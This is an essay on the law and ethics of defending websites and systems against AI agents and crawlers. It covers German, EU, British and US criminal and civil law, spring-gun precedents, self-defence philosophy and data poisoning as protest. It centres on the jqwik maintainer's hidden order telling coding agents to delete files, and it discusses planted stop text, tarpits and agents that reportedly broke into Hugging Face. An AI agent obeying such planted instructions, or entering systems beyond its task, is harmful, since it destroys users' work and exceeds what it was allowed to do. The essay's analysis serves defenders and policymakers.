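Section 32 of the German Criminal Code permits an act that is necessary to stop a present, unlawful attack on oneself or someone else, including an attack on property or data. The defender must choose the mildest measure that would reliably work, and may harm only the attacker. The defender does not generally have to show that the harm prevented was greater than the harm done, but courts reject self-defence when the two are grossly out of proportion.

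Section 34, on necessity, can justify harm to a bystander but has stricter conditions. There must be a present danger that the defender cannot avert in any other way, and the interest protected must substantially outweigh the one harmed. The act must also be an appropriate way to avert the danger.

If a criminal sends an agent to steal a company's data, a defender who stops it with planted text has a very strong case under section 32, because the attack is under way and stopping it does the criminal little harm. A defender who takes over the machine running the agent has a much weaker case. If the machine belongs to another victim, section 32 does not cover harm to that victim, and section 34 is unlikely to help a defender who could have blocked the connection.

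German lawyers usually understand an attack as human conduct, so self-defence may not apply when nobody told the agent to break in, as with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. A German company in Hugging Face's position might have to rely on necessity instead. It could probably justify text that only halted the agents, since its customers' private data would far outweigh a few hours of an unauthorised agent's work.

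### Would a German court convict the developer of jqwik?

Johannes Link reports that two lawyers told him it would be extremely difficult to make a case against him. Nobody has shown that an agent deleted anything after reading his hidden order, and this is the best support for their view. Without a deletion, there is neither a completed offence under section 303a nor the disruption that section 303b requires.

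A prosecutor could still allege an attempt, but would have to prove that Link at least accepted that agents would delete other people's data. Link could say that he trusted agents to refuse, or thought that anyone who ignored his notice had accepted the risk. The wording of the order and his hiding it from the terminal count against him. His notice also only discouraged AI use, so people who ignored it did not thereby consent to deletion.

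When an attempt begins also matters. In 1997 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a pharmacist who had left out a bottle of poisoned schnapps for burglars who might return. The court held that if an offender thinks it merely possible that a victim will come, the attempt starts only when someone arrives and is about to fall into the trap. No burglar came back, so the pharmacist had not attempted murder. Ramon Batllet's coding agent, by contrast, read Link's order and refused to carry it out, which looks more like a failed attempt than mere preparation.

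German law exempts people from punishment for an attempt if they voluntarily prevent its completion. Link replaced the order within four days, which might help him with copies that no agent had yet read, but he was under heavy public pressure by then, so the change may not count as voluntary. The exemption would not cover an attempt that had already failed on Batllet's computer.

Procedural rules may protect Link better than any of these arguments. Prosecutors can normally pursue these offences only at the victim's request, unless they see a special public interest in the case. The victim must make that request within three months of learning about the act and who did it. Link published jqwik under his own name, so anyone who found the order in late May had to request prosecution by late August.

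Another possible charge is preparing the offence, which section 303a also covers (lexmea, *§ 303a StGB*). But the provision it refers to covers programs whose purpose is to commit such a crime, and the purpose of jqwik is to test software.

Self-defence would be a poor argument for Link. A programmer who runs jqwik within its licence is not attacking him unlawfully. AI companies might be attackers if they infringed his copyright, but the order threatened their customers' files. Necessity also fails, as it probably would in the United States, because he could have made a visible request instead.

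The lawyers were therefore probably right that a conviction would be hard to obtain, mainly because prosecutors would have to prove intent and find a victim who had complained in time. "Extremely difficult" seems a little strong for an attempt, though. The advice does not imply that the order was lawful, and it would be much less useful to a developer whose order had worked.

### The European Union's minimum rules

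The German offences must meet a minimum set by *Directive 2013/40/EU* of the European Parliament and of the Council (2013). The directive requires member states to create crimes in their own law rather than creating them itself. They may go further than the minimum. Denmark is not bound by the directive, and Britain has left the EU.

Article 4 requires states to punish anyone who seriously hinders or interrupts a system by entering, transmitting, deleting or altering data, or by making data inaccessible. Article 5 covers deleting, damaging, altering or suppressing data. Both apply only to intentional acts done "without right", and states may exempt minor cases. Ordering an agent to delete data easily fits Article 5 if the agent obeys. Text that makes an agent abandon its task alters nobody's files, and would fall under Article 4 only if the interruption was serious.

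An act is "without right" under the directive if the system's owner has not authorised it or national law does not permit it. A passage on the directive in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of countries' cyber policies, explains that the phrase is meant to protect people who have either the owner's authorisation or permission under national law. A country can therefore apply its ordinary rules on self-defence, although the definition, read literally, could make lawful self-defence a crime because an attacker never authorises it.

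That reading also fits the phrase's origin. The directive builds on the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention), whose Articles 4 and 5 cover interference with data and systems in very similar words. The convention's explanatory report states that conduct may be justified by consent, self-defence or necessity. The convention also lets countries limit the data offence to cases of serious harm, much as the directive lets them exempt minor cases.

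According to the directive's preamble, a case may be minor if the damage or risk is insignificant. Delaying an agent for a few minutes in a tarpit would surely qualify, and deleting one test that its owner restores the same day might too. Countries can choose whether to exempt minor cases, so a defender has to check whether the country concerned has done so.

### How the laws compare

| | State of mind | Does temporary impairment count? | Is self-defence available? |
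|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, section 3 | Knowing the act is unauthorised, and intending impairment or being reckless about it | Yes | Not in the Act; the general law is untested on planted text |
| Germany, sections 303a and 303b | Intent, including acceptance of a result the person foresees | Doubtful for a brief loss of data; yes for a significant disruption of important processing | Yes, under section 32, with necessity under section 34 |
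| EU minimum, Articles 4 and 5 | Intent | Yes, if it seriously hinders or interrupts a system | Left to national law |

### When the people and computers are in different countries

Criminal courts apply their own country's criminal law, so more than one country may be able to prosecute the same act. Britain can prosecute a section 3 offence if the defender or the affected computer was in the country at the time. It can also prosecute a British national who acted abroad, if the act was also a crime there. German law looks at where the offender acted and where the harm happened or was meant to happen. The CFAA covers many computers outside the United States.

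Suppose a site owner in Lyon rents a server in Frankfurt and puts an instruction to delete files on a page there. A user in Dublin sends an agent to the page, and the agent wipes files in an Irish data centre. Under Article 12 of the directive, France must have jurisdiction because the owner acted there, and Ireland because the damaged system is there. Germany has a weaker claim, since only the page was hosted there. If the agent had been working on files in London instead, Britain could prosecute wherever the user was. Site owners will often not know where an agent's files are.

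The outcome can depend on the country. If an agent on a laptop in Manchester read jqwik's order but did not follow it, a British prosecutor would not need to show that anything was deleted, that the user complained within three months, or that Link wanted the agent to obey. Recklessness would be enough. However, Germany's constitution generally forbids extraditing German citizens to countries outside the EU, so a British court would be unlikely to try Link unless he left Germany.

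## Traps and the defence of property in civil law

A programmer whose agent has deleted a week's work may want compensation more than a prosecution. A civil claimant only has to show that their version of events is more likely than not, and ordinary civil claims don't have the CFAA's $5,000 threshold. But nearly all of these claims require a real loss, and the defender may argue that they were protecting their own property, a defence whose limits judges set mostly in cases about guns, dogs and poultry.

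### What an injured person could sue for

*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), decided by the Supreme Court of California, is the leading case on trespass to chattels, or interference with movable property such as a computer. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticising the company, each to as many as 35,000 staff addresses. When Intel tried to block him, he switched to other computers. The majority rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. It did not count the time employees spent reading the emails. It also did not count the hours Intel's staff spent trying to block them, because it thought it circular to treat the effort of preventing an injury as the injury.

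A user whose agent deletes files on a planted order has a good claim under this test. Ramon Batllet analysed jqwik after finding the order, but he probably has no claim, because his agent had refused to obey it and his computer was unharmed. The operator of a halted agent also has a weak claim, because the court required a loss of use long enough for someone to estimate what it cost, and an operator can often restart an agent at once. A later California ruling, as summarised by the law firm Severson, held that copying files is not a trespass to chattels if the files stay intact and usable. A defender who copied an attacker's files might therefore avoid this claim, though not one under the CFAA.

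If the files are permanently lost, the user might instead sue for conversion, and the wrongdoer may then have to pay the full value of the property. American courts disagree about whether data alone counts as property that can be converted.

Negligence covers defenders who meant no harm but were careless. A site owner might put text meant for attackers on a public page, where it stops a customer's agent halfway through a job. The customer would have to show that the owner owed them a duty of care, that a reasonable owner would have put the text somewhere safer, and that they lost something as a result. Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, so it is harder to recover for a missed deadline than for a damaged machine.

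A misrepresentation claim fits poisoned data better than planted instructions, because an instruction such as "delete these files" is neither true nor false. Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance, in *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, list fraud among the possible claims over deliberately corrupted training data, along with nuisance, libel and misappropriation, and warn that the First Amendment limits them. Fraud generally requires the victim to have had good reason to rely on the false statement. A developer that trains on whatever its crawler finds will struggle to show this, and an intruder who trusted a decoy password could not. A scientist who downloaded a dataset from someone who had vouched for it would have a much stronger claim.

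A claim for interference with business can be brought against someone who deliberately disrupts another's contracts or expected trade, and it doesn't require harm to a computer. The *Hamidi* court mentioned it as a claim that might succeed where trespass failed. A small scraping company bankrupted by a tarpit might bring this claim. In California, though, a company that has lost only expected business must show that the defender's conduct was wrongful for some reason other than the interference itself, and it isn't obviously wrongful to send useless pages to a crawler that keeps requesting them.

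### The privilege to protect property

The rule applied against Intel also limits website owners who sue crawlers. In 2000 eBay won an order against Bidder's Edge, whose crawler made about 100,000 requests a day. The court granted the order mainly because it feared that others would do the same and overload the site. Ticketmaster lost a similar claim that year because the defendant's crawler used very little of its system and there was no sign that others would follow.

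The actual-harm rule exists partly because owners can protect their property without suing. The *Hamidi* majority quoted the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which explains that owners don't need a lawsuit over trivial meddling because they may use "reasonable force to protect [their] possession against even harmless interference". If a small site's server copes with an unwanted crawler, the site's owner may have no claim but still be entitled to block the crawler.

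*The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) sets out how much force the law allows an owner to use against an intruder. The owner must first tell the intruder to stop, unless that would obviously be futile or dangerous. If the intrusion threatens no harm, the owner may use only the mildest force, plus whatever it takes to overcome resistance. Force likely to kill or seriously injure is generally lawful only if the intruder threatens somebody's life or limb.

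An owner who is present can follow these rules, but many owners can't be, so they leave a device to do the work.

### Two spring-gun cases

A spring gun fires when someone disturbs a wire attached to it. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), English judges ruled against a man who had stepped on a wire while gathering nuts in a wood that he knew contained hidden spring guns.

The defendant in *Bird v Holbrook* (1828) grew expensive tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took plants worth £20, he set a spring gun there and gave no warning. The gun wounded the plaintiff, who had gone in to fetch a stray peafowl. The Court of Common Pleas held that he could recover damages because he had no notice of the gun. Chief Justice Best thought the owner's silence showed that he wanted to injure trespassers rather than deter them. Justice Burrough stated a broader principle: "no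 man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". But the court did not overrule *Ilott*, so the case doesn't establish that an owner who gave notice would be liable. Parliament had already made setting spring guns a crime in 1827, except inside a dwelling house at night.

The defendants in *Katko v. Briney*, Edward and Bertha Briney, owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. They boarded up the windows and put up "no trespass" signs, and in June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to fire when the bedroom door opened. Mr Briney first aimed at stomach height, then lowered the gun to the legs at his wife's suggestion. No sign warned of the gun. A month later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door, and the shot destroyed part of his shin bone. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation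 and $10,000 in punitive damages.

In *Katko v. Briney*, Chief Justice Moore (1971) upheld the award. The court decided that an owner may not protect an unoccupied building with a device likely to kill or seriously injure, even against a thief. The trial judge had told the jury that the rule has an exception for intruders who are committing a violent felony or endangering life. Katko's guilty plea to larceny did not defeat his claim. The court left open whether punitive damages were proper, because the Brineys had not raised the point at trial. One judge dissented, partly because he thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to shoot intruders or only to frighten them. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a trap that is meant for people and can seriously injure them.

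### How far the comparison goes

Meyerowitz (2019) asked in *Landmarks* what *Katko* means for security robots. The spring gun's main defect is that, as Bohlen and Burns observed, a device can't distinguish a lawful visitor from an intruder, adjust how much force it uses or give a warning at the right moment. Planted text and tarpits share this defect. Lee and Park's kill switch, for instance, also hindered a harmless agent.

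But the courts were strict about spring guns because they valued human safety above property, and a software trap usually threatens only data and time. *Katko* would become relevant again if an agent controlled a hospital's systems or a factory's machinery, where a planted instruction could injure someone.

Barbed wire is a better comparison for the milder traps. Bohlen and Burns found that courts accepted barbed wire and broken glass on walls, even though barbed wire sometimes hurts a harmless trespasser slightly more than the owner could lawfully have done in person. They would also allow an unusual device if it was unlikely to cause serious injury, the harm was not out of proportion to the property protected, and the owner had taken reasonable steps to warn likely intruders. A tarpit that is marked off-limits to crawlers in robots.txt easily meets those conditions. Text hidden in a decoy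 password carries no warning, but an agent already going through stolen passwords has ignored clearer refusals than a notice would give.

The closest precedent for an order to delete files is *Johnson v. Patterson*, an 1840 Connecticut decision. A man told his neighbour that he would put out poison, then scattered poisoned meal on his own land to kill the neighbour's trespassing fowls. Judge Sherman accepted that the notice was sufficient but still found the man liable. The man could have sued, and the law would not have let him kill the birds in person for a mere trespass.

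Owners who are present sometimes have a right to destroy property. In 1886 an Illinois court upheld a verdict for a farmer who had shot a neighbour's hound while it was running through his wheat. The court said that a jury should consider the animal's value, the damage it was likely to do, whether something milder would have worked and how urgent the matter was. These factors all favour halting an agent in the middle of a theft. Timing also matters. In 1807 an English court refused to excuse a man who shot a dog just after it had dropped his fowl. A victim who wipes an attacker's computer after the attack has ended is in much the same position, unless stolen data is about to spread.

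A software trap also differs from a gun in that it works only if the visitor's own agent obeys it, so the defender might say that the agent did the damage. One of the judges in *Ilott* made a similar argument, that a trespasser who knows about the gun fires it himself by treading on the wire. Sherman answered that the trespasser hopes to avoid the shot, whereas the person who set the gun intends it. That answer applies equally well to planted orders, because the person who wrote the order wants the files deleted and the programmer doesn't. An agent's ability to refuse makes the harm less likely, but it is a poor excuse for someone who hoped the agent would obey.

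The comparison with trespassers in any case favours jqwik's developer too much. Even the defenders of *Ilott* conceded that an owner would be liable for setting a spring gun on a path his neighbour had a right to use, whatever notice he gave. A programmer with an open licence to run a library is more like that neighbour than like the trespasser gathering nuts in *Ilott*.

Liability to bystanders is harder to determine. Bohlen and Burns compare a person hurt by a protective device to one hit by a stray bullet fired in self-defence, where the shooter is liable only if the risk to others was undue. Stopping an agent that runs on a hijacked computer poses little risk to the computer's owner, but wiping the computer poses a large one. Attackers use other people's machines often enough that a defender ought to expect it.

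### What warnings and disclaimers can do

A warning helps a defender whose measure is already reasonable, and can take the place of the request to stop that an owner would make in person, but it cannot make excessive force lawful. The Restatement, which *Katko* quotes, says that an owner does not gain a privilege to inflict serious harm by a device merely by announcing it. According to Bohlen and Burns, a trespasser who takes a chance on a known danger does not consent to the injury either.

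A warning also has to reach the person at risk. jqwik's warning did not mention the deletion order until Batllet had found it, so it could hardly support an argument that users had accepted that risk.

Licence terms are more useful to a defender, but mainly when the harm was an honest mistake. If a tarpit program has a bug that takes down its user's server, the usual open-source disclaimer may well defeat the user's claim.

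A contract clause that limits liability is unlikely to protect someone who planted the harm on purpose. A California statute invalidates contracts that exempt a person from responsibility for "willful injury to the person or property of another". Justice Liu (2025) applied it in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*, where the owner of a barbecue sauce alleged that its manufacturer had secretly promised to copy the recipe for a large customer. The manufacturer relied on a clause that ruled out damages for lost profits. The court held that a contract can't limit or exclude damages for wilful injury, even if two businesses bargained over the clause. It assumed, without deciding, that the manufacturer's alleged conduct was wilful injury.

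A developer might reply that he expected agents to refuse the order, so he didn't wilfully injure anyone. That could reduce the wrong to gross negligence, but California courts generally won't enforce a release for that either, though they enforce some for ordinary negligence. German law, which is more likely to govern a claim against Link, also forbids people from excluding liability for intentional harm in advance.

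Disclaimers also normally bind only people who accepted them. If a freelance programmer's agent deletes a client's files, the client may never have agreed to the library's licence.

### The user's own fault

A user who lets an agent change any file on a computer, and keeps no backup, has arguably been careless. If the defender was also merely careless, most American states reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. A user who lost $10,000 and was found by a jury to be 30% at fault would receive $7,000. In many states, the user receives nothing if their share is more than half (in some, half or more), and in a few, a user who was at fault at all receives nothing.

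Narrower permissions might have prevented the deletion, while a backup would only have reduced the loss. If restoring the files would have cost $500, a court might blame the user for much of the other $9,500 of the loss. It should be more hesitant to blame the user for losing work written that afternoon, which even careful people may not have backed up yet. The agent's developer may also deserve some of the blame if a reasonably designed agent would have asked before deleting anything.

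These reductions help a defender much less if they meant the files to be deleted. Bohlen and Burns wrote that a victim's fault had never been a defence for a person who "takes advantage of another's carelessness" to injure them intentionally, and a destructive prompt injection fits that description. Some American states now let juries compare deliberate and careless wrongs. German courts can also weigh both sides' fault, but they usually make a person who caused the loss on purpose bear all of it. The argument that users should have restricted their agents' access is therefore strongest for a defender whose text stopped the wrong agent by accident, and weakest for one who relied on the agent having too much access.

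## The ethics of sabotage in self-defence

A defender who escapes a lawsuit may still have done wrong, since the victim may have lost too little to sue over or never found out whom to sue. Philosophers have studied defensive harm mostly through imaginary killings, but destroying files or wasting computing time raises a similar problem, because the defender avoids harm by making somebody else suffer it.

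### When defensive harm is justified

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two main justifications for defensive harm. One is that the attacker is *liable* to the harm, which means that his victim doesn't wrong him by inflicting it and owes him no compensation. In the simplest case, a jealous man tries to murder someone who can survive only by killing him. Most philosophers think the attacker has no right against being killed.

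The other justification is that the harm is the lesser evil. An engineer might divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his rights, so the benefit has to be much greater than the harm to him, and he would have a claim to compensation if he survived.

To be liable, a person must normally pose a wrongful threat, one that would violate somebody's rights. Philosophers disagree about what else is required. On the culpability account, the person must also deserve blame. The responsibility account requires only that the person knowingly chose to do something risky. Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account requires neither. On her view, someone trapped at the bottom of a well may kill an innocent person blown in by the wind if the falling person would otherwise crush them.

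Proportionality limits how much harm a defender may do, so nobody may use a flamethrower to prevent a slap. The philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes two kinds. Narrow proportionality covers harm to people who are liable to defensive harm, and a defender may sometimes do them more harm than they threatened. Wide proportionality covers harm to bystanders, which only a considerably greater good can justify.

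Defensive harm is necessary only if no less harmful measure would have protected the defender, but harm to a liable person counts for less than harm to anyone else. Suppose a victim can escape either by pushing the attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping and breaking their own arm. The victim may push the attacker, even though a broken leg is worse. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, extends this to bystanders, concluding that a victim should break a threatener's arm rather than inflict a smaller injury on an innocent person.

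This helps site owners answer people who tell them to just buy a bigger server or put everything behind a password. DseWiki's password ended 25 years of open editing, and an owner need not accept such a loss to spare the operator of an abusive crawler a small expense. McMahan's point also means that a defence that harms an abusive AI company a lot can be better than one that harms its innocent customers a little.

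### Who is responsible for what an agent does

Critics of Thomson object that her view would make a falling stone a violator of rights, since a stone has no right to kill anyone either. If today's agents are more like stones than people, they can't be liable to anything, and stopping one doesn't wrong it. The moral question is then about the people who own the files, pay for the computing or want the task done.

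Two imaginary cases help show whether an agent's user is liable to defensive harm. In the first, a careful driver with a well-maintained car loses control and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan thinks she is liable, because she chose to drive knowing that it carries some risk. In the second, a man makes a call on a phone that a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb. He is not liable, because he had no reason to suspect anything. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls someone like the driver a "minimally responsible threatener", meaning a person who bears some responsibility for a wrongful threat but isn't culpable.

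Someone who asks an agent to buy a kettle has about as little reason to expect a break-in as the man with the phone, but a user who gives an agent wide access and tells it to finish a job by any means is at least as responsible as the driver. Users will also find it harder to plead ignorance as reports of misbehaving agents accumulate. Many philosophers still doubt that bad luck in a permissible activity is enough to make someone liable to be killed, though it is easier to accept that such a person should put up with an interrupted task.

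The developer is often further from the harm but more responsible for it. In one example, a woman makes arrows, another poisons them, and a man shoots them at a victim. It seems wrong to say that only the archer is liable. A developer that builds its crawler to disregard refusals is more like the archer, because no user is involved. OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face, but it had weakened their safeguards and set them to attack software, which is much riskier than driving to work. If a well-trained agent breaks in because a customer disguised the request, the developer has only enabled the harm, and some philosophers think it is harder to justify holding enablers liable.

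When several people share responsibility and the harm can't be divided among them, McMahan thinks the most responsible person should bear it. Planted orders to delete files usually harm someone less responsible, because the user loses the work even when the developer made the choices that caused the problem.

Sometimes neither the developer nor the user is responsible. An agent may go wrong in a way no reasonable developer or user could have foreseen, or may be running on a hijacked computer whose owner knows nothing about it. The defender then has to rely on the lesser-evil justification. This justifies stopping the agent, since an interruption does so little harm to its user or the computer's owner, but it rarely justifies wiping the machine.

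### Five visitors

**A polite crawler** follows robots.txt and requests pages slowly. The owner may still turn it away without justifying the refusal as self-defence, because nobody has a right to the pages. Even polite copying may violate an artist's rights, but this crawler will leave if the artist publishes a refusal, so anything more harmful is unnecessary.

**A crawler that ignores refusals** poses a wrongful threat if it overloads a server or takes work its operator has no right to copy. The operator is responsible for that threat, and a tarpit that wastes some of the operator's computing time is a proportionate response. Whether the tarpit is necessary depends on how well it works. The developer of Iocaine, one such tarpit, had to go back to blocking during a flood of requests.

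Poisoned data is harder to justify because it mostly harms the model's users, who are bystanders. One site's poison also does very little to protect that site. Some philosophers defend a cornered man who shoots one or two of the gang about to kill him, even though this can't save him, on the ground that he is upholding his honour or protesting against the wrong. But he shoots at his attackers, so his example doesn't justify a futile defence that would harm bystanders.

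A shopper's agent usually acts for a customer who is entitled to shop. The store may lose advertising revenue, but customers have no duty to look at its advertisements. The store can block the agent, as Amazon did with Muse. Planting an instruction that makes the agent buy the wrong goods would harm a customer who has threatened nobody. If the agent is damaging the site, the store may stop it and should tell the customer why.

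A coding agent that uses a free library within the terms of its licence doesn't threaten the library's author, so sabotaging the agent fails the first condition for defensive harm. An author who dislikes the use can still ask agents to stay away.

**An intruder** is the easiest case. It threatens private data or working systems, and planted text that halts it does hardly any damage, so the defender need not know who sent the intruder. Someone who deliberately provokes an attack may lose some of the right to resist it, but a decoy password inside a company's network is hardly provocation, because it draws only an agent that is already searching for passwords.

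### Hitting back at an intruder's machine

In *Ethics of Hacking Back*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) sets out a case for going further without taking a side. He reasons that people give up using force privately in return for the state's protection, so if the police can't protect them from cyberattack, some of that power may return to them. This would be self-defence rather than vigilantism, which he describes as acting privately when a court could reliably provide a remedy, or using more force than defence requires.

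The usual objection is that attackers work through other people's computers. Lin answers that the police may shoot a man forced to commit an armed robbery without finding out whether he is guilty. But Lin admits the comparison is imperfect, because the robber is still pointing a gun, while a cyberattacker may no longer be a danger. Pursuing the attacker would then be more like shooting at a fleeing thief.

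That admission weakens the case considerably, because a victim can usually end an attack by disconnecting. Many philosophers think even a culpable attacker keeps a right not to be seriously harmed if the victim can easily avoid harming them. A company that never arranged a way to cut its own network access would also have a weak claim that sabotage was necessary, like someone who deliberately leaves a stun gun at home and then has to use a pistol.

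Lin thinks automatic counterattacks are less objectionable than booby traps in a house, because innocent visitors don't break through cyberdefences unwittingly. That was reasonable in 2016, but a person can now send an agent on a harmless errand and never learn that it broke in somewhere. He also doubts that hacking back would lead to war, and again treats that fear as exaggerated in *Hacking Back Is Ethical in the Cyber Frontier*. *On Hacking Back* (2025) is more cautious and warns of misattribution, collateral damage and retaliation even when a government has authorised the operation.

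### What a detector's mistakes do to the argument

Defences that run unattended need some way to pick their targets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a website has 10,000 visits a day, 200 of them from unwanted crawlers. Its detector catches 95% of the crawler visits and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted crawlers | 190 | 10 | 200 |
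| Everyone else | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Of the 288 flagged visits, 98 (34%) are innocent, even though the detector sounds accurate, because innocent visits are so much more common than unwanted ones. In general, if a share *p* of visits is unwanted, and the detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the innocent share of flagged visits is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]. With only 20 unwanted crawlers a day, the innocent share would be 84%. If 99% of visits were unwanted, it would be about one in 9,400.

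If the site shows flagged visitors a one-second puzzle, this adds less than two minutes a day in total to the 98 innocent visits, and most of these visitors then reach the page. That is a small burden for slowing down 190 crawlers. The main worry is that the detector may flag the same people every day, including some whose browsers can't run the puzzle, so the site should offer them another way in.

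Suppose the site instead shows flagged visitors an order to delete files. Human readers will ignore it, but say that 30 of the 98 innocent visits come from people's agents and that one agent in ten obeys. Three people a day would lose files, or more than a thousand a year. The 190 crawlers would probably copy the order without obeying it, because they only collect pages, so the defence would harm innocent people and have little effect on its targets. Even a detector with a tenth as many false alarms would leave about 110 victims a year.

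A defender can act on good evidence and still harm the wrong person. In another of the philosophers' cases, a homeowner aims a gun at a stranded motorist because she mistakes him for his identical twin, an escaped murderer. She isn't to blame for the mistake, but on the responsibility account she is liable to defensive harm because she chose to threaten an innocent man. By the same reasoning, a defender who reasonably but mistakenly destroys someone's files should at least pay for the damage.

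### Data poisoning as civil disobedience

Some defenders want to change how AI companies behave, whether or not their actions protect anything of their own. In a 2026 essay in Stuff, Tanner and two Monash University colleagues argue that data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience. They write that poisoning could serve the principles of justice on which democratic institutions rest if AI companies operate with state approval in ways that damage people's privacy, copyright, work or safety. They compare it to older sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls.

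That example also shows the difficulty, since it is the guests who get salt in their coffee. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that, because people trust AI systems too much, poisoning models could similarly add to the harms it is meant to resist.

The essay quotes the political philosopher John Rawls, but poisoners would find it hard to meet his conditions for civil disobedience. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually intended to change the law or government policy. People who practise it act openly, give fair notice and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they are sincere and still respect the legal system. They appeal to the majority's sense of justice and can't rely solely on their own interests. Rawls also expects them to try ordinary political appeals first and to protest against clear and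 substantial injustice.

He has in mind injustices such as denying a minority the vote. He thinks disputes about economic policy usually belong in ordinary politics, because reasonable people disagree about the facts and self-interest distorts their judgement. Complaints about lost jobs or unpaid copying look more like those disputes, while a serious invasion of privacy might fit his theory better.

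Secrecy is the more basic objection. Poison Fountain publishes its aims, but its faulty code works only if developers fail to recognise it. A programmer who receives a bad answer months later won't recognise it as a protest. Rawls would probably classify this as militant action, which aims to disrupt an order that the militant considers too unjust to change by persuasion. He accepts that such action is sometimes justified, though not as civil disobedience.

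Other philosophers require less openness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. They argue that advance notice can let the authorities prevent a protest, and that protesters need only take responsibility afterwards. On that view, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance count as civil disobedience, because he copied the documents secretly but later identified himself. Some philosophers also accept minor property damage that clearly relates to the protest's message. Others call covert action "uncivil" and leave open whether it is justified.

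An artist using Nightshade could meet these looser conditions, and might also meet Rawls's demand for notice. The artist can sign the pictures and announce that they are treated, and loses nothing if developers then leave the pictures alone. If poisoning is legal, it isn't civil disobedience, and the remaining question is whether the protest does more harm than it should.

### Withholding and spoiling data to gain bargaining power

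Vincent and colleagues base a different argument on the bargaining power that people get from their data. AI companies depend on what the public writes, posts and clicks, but the public has little say in how the companies use it. *Data leverage* is the power that comes from this dependence. People exercise it when they use their data to harm a company's technology or help a competitor's, or threaten to do either. In a data strike, people stop supplying data or delete what they have already given. In data poisoning, they supply bad data instead.

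Rawls says civil disobedience may warn but is not itself a threat, so data leverage is closer to a labour strike. Strikes can be fair, and a data strike is easy to defend because people generally don't owe companies their future posts. But a small strike may have little effect, because each addition of data often improves a model less than the last. Vincent and colleagues suggest targeting particular kinds of data or recruiting especially active users. They also cite a 2021 case in which the United States Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them. Similar orders would make deletion a much stronger threat.

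Poisoning data is more harmful than striking and a worse bargaining tool. Strikers can go back to work when the employer agrees to their terms, but poisoners can't remove bad data from a trained model. A company has little reason to make concessions if the damage will continue anyway. If the poisoning is anonymous and comes without a specific demand, the company also has nothing to agree to.

### Judging Link's claim

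Johannes Link called jqwik's deletion order self-defence. The best argument for this claim starts with 110 people who each pour a litre of water into a bath so that a murderer can drown someone. Each contribution is tiny and makes no difference, yet it seems permissible to kill one of the helpers if that is the only way for the victim to escape. Programmers who pay for coding agents also make small contributions to an industry that Link believes is doing serious harm, and he threatened only some of their files, many of which they could restore.

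But the helpers know they are assisting a murder, and killing one of them saves the victim. Most programmers reasonably believe they are using an ordinary tool, and deleting their tests would not stop any company from copying anyone's work. The order therefore fails the necessity condition even if Link is right about the industry. It probably fails proportionality too, because people with so little responsibility are liable to very little harm.

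The order was also a breach of trust. *When the maintainer is the attacker* points out that the usual checks on software updates assume the maintainer isn't openly attacking users. Some philosophers think harm is worse when it comes from someone with a special duty to protect us. An unpaid maintainer has no general duty to look after users, but users do rely on the maintainer not to turn an update against them.

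Link's release is easier to defend as protest. He acted under his own name, for reasons beyond his own interests, and dared his critics to sue him. *Protestware for coding agents* (2026) reports that the name of the relevant function in the published source code referred to a message for coding agents. A philosopher who asks only that protesters take responsibility afterwards could reasonably say that Link acted openly.

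Link's action wasn't open enough by Rawls's standard, because he hid the order and gave the people whose files were at risk no fair notice of it. He addressed it to their software, which can't reconsider whether something is just. Threatening other people's work also obscured his message, and much of the argument that followed was about whether he had written malware. A visible objection that left everyone's files alone would have been lawful protest and wouldn't have needed self-defence or civil disobedience to excuse it.

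## Whether the law should protect or restrict these defences

A company that hides a stop instruction among its passwords has to guess how a court would apply a law written for human hackers. Lawmakers could leave such cases to prosecutors and courts, as they mostly do now. They could create a safe harbour, a rule that shields specified conduct from liability, or prohibit some defences. They could also make a website's refusal binding on AI companies, so fewer website owners would need to defend themselves.

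Leaving the law as it is has done little visible harm so far, since there is no reported case against a defender. But legal uncertainty discourages careful people more than reckless ones. *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), by the lawyers Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, advises companies considering offensive operations not to rely on informal promises that the government won't prosecute. A company with lawyers may apply the same caution to a much milder defence, while a lone developer with a grievance probably won't ask a lawyer first.

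### The case for protection

An attacking agent can do serious damage within minutes, whereas Amazon's court case against Perplexity was still unresolved after ten months. Unlike Amazon, the volunteers behind a site like DseWiki usually can't afford to sue, and they may not have lost the $5,000 that a CFAA claim generally requires.

The Justice Department prosecuted only 153 computer-fraud cases in 2015 and 165 in 2017, according to the findings in two versions of a hack-back bill. The figures are old and leave out other ways of stopping criminals, such as seizing their servers, but they suggest that most victims can't expect a prosecution.

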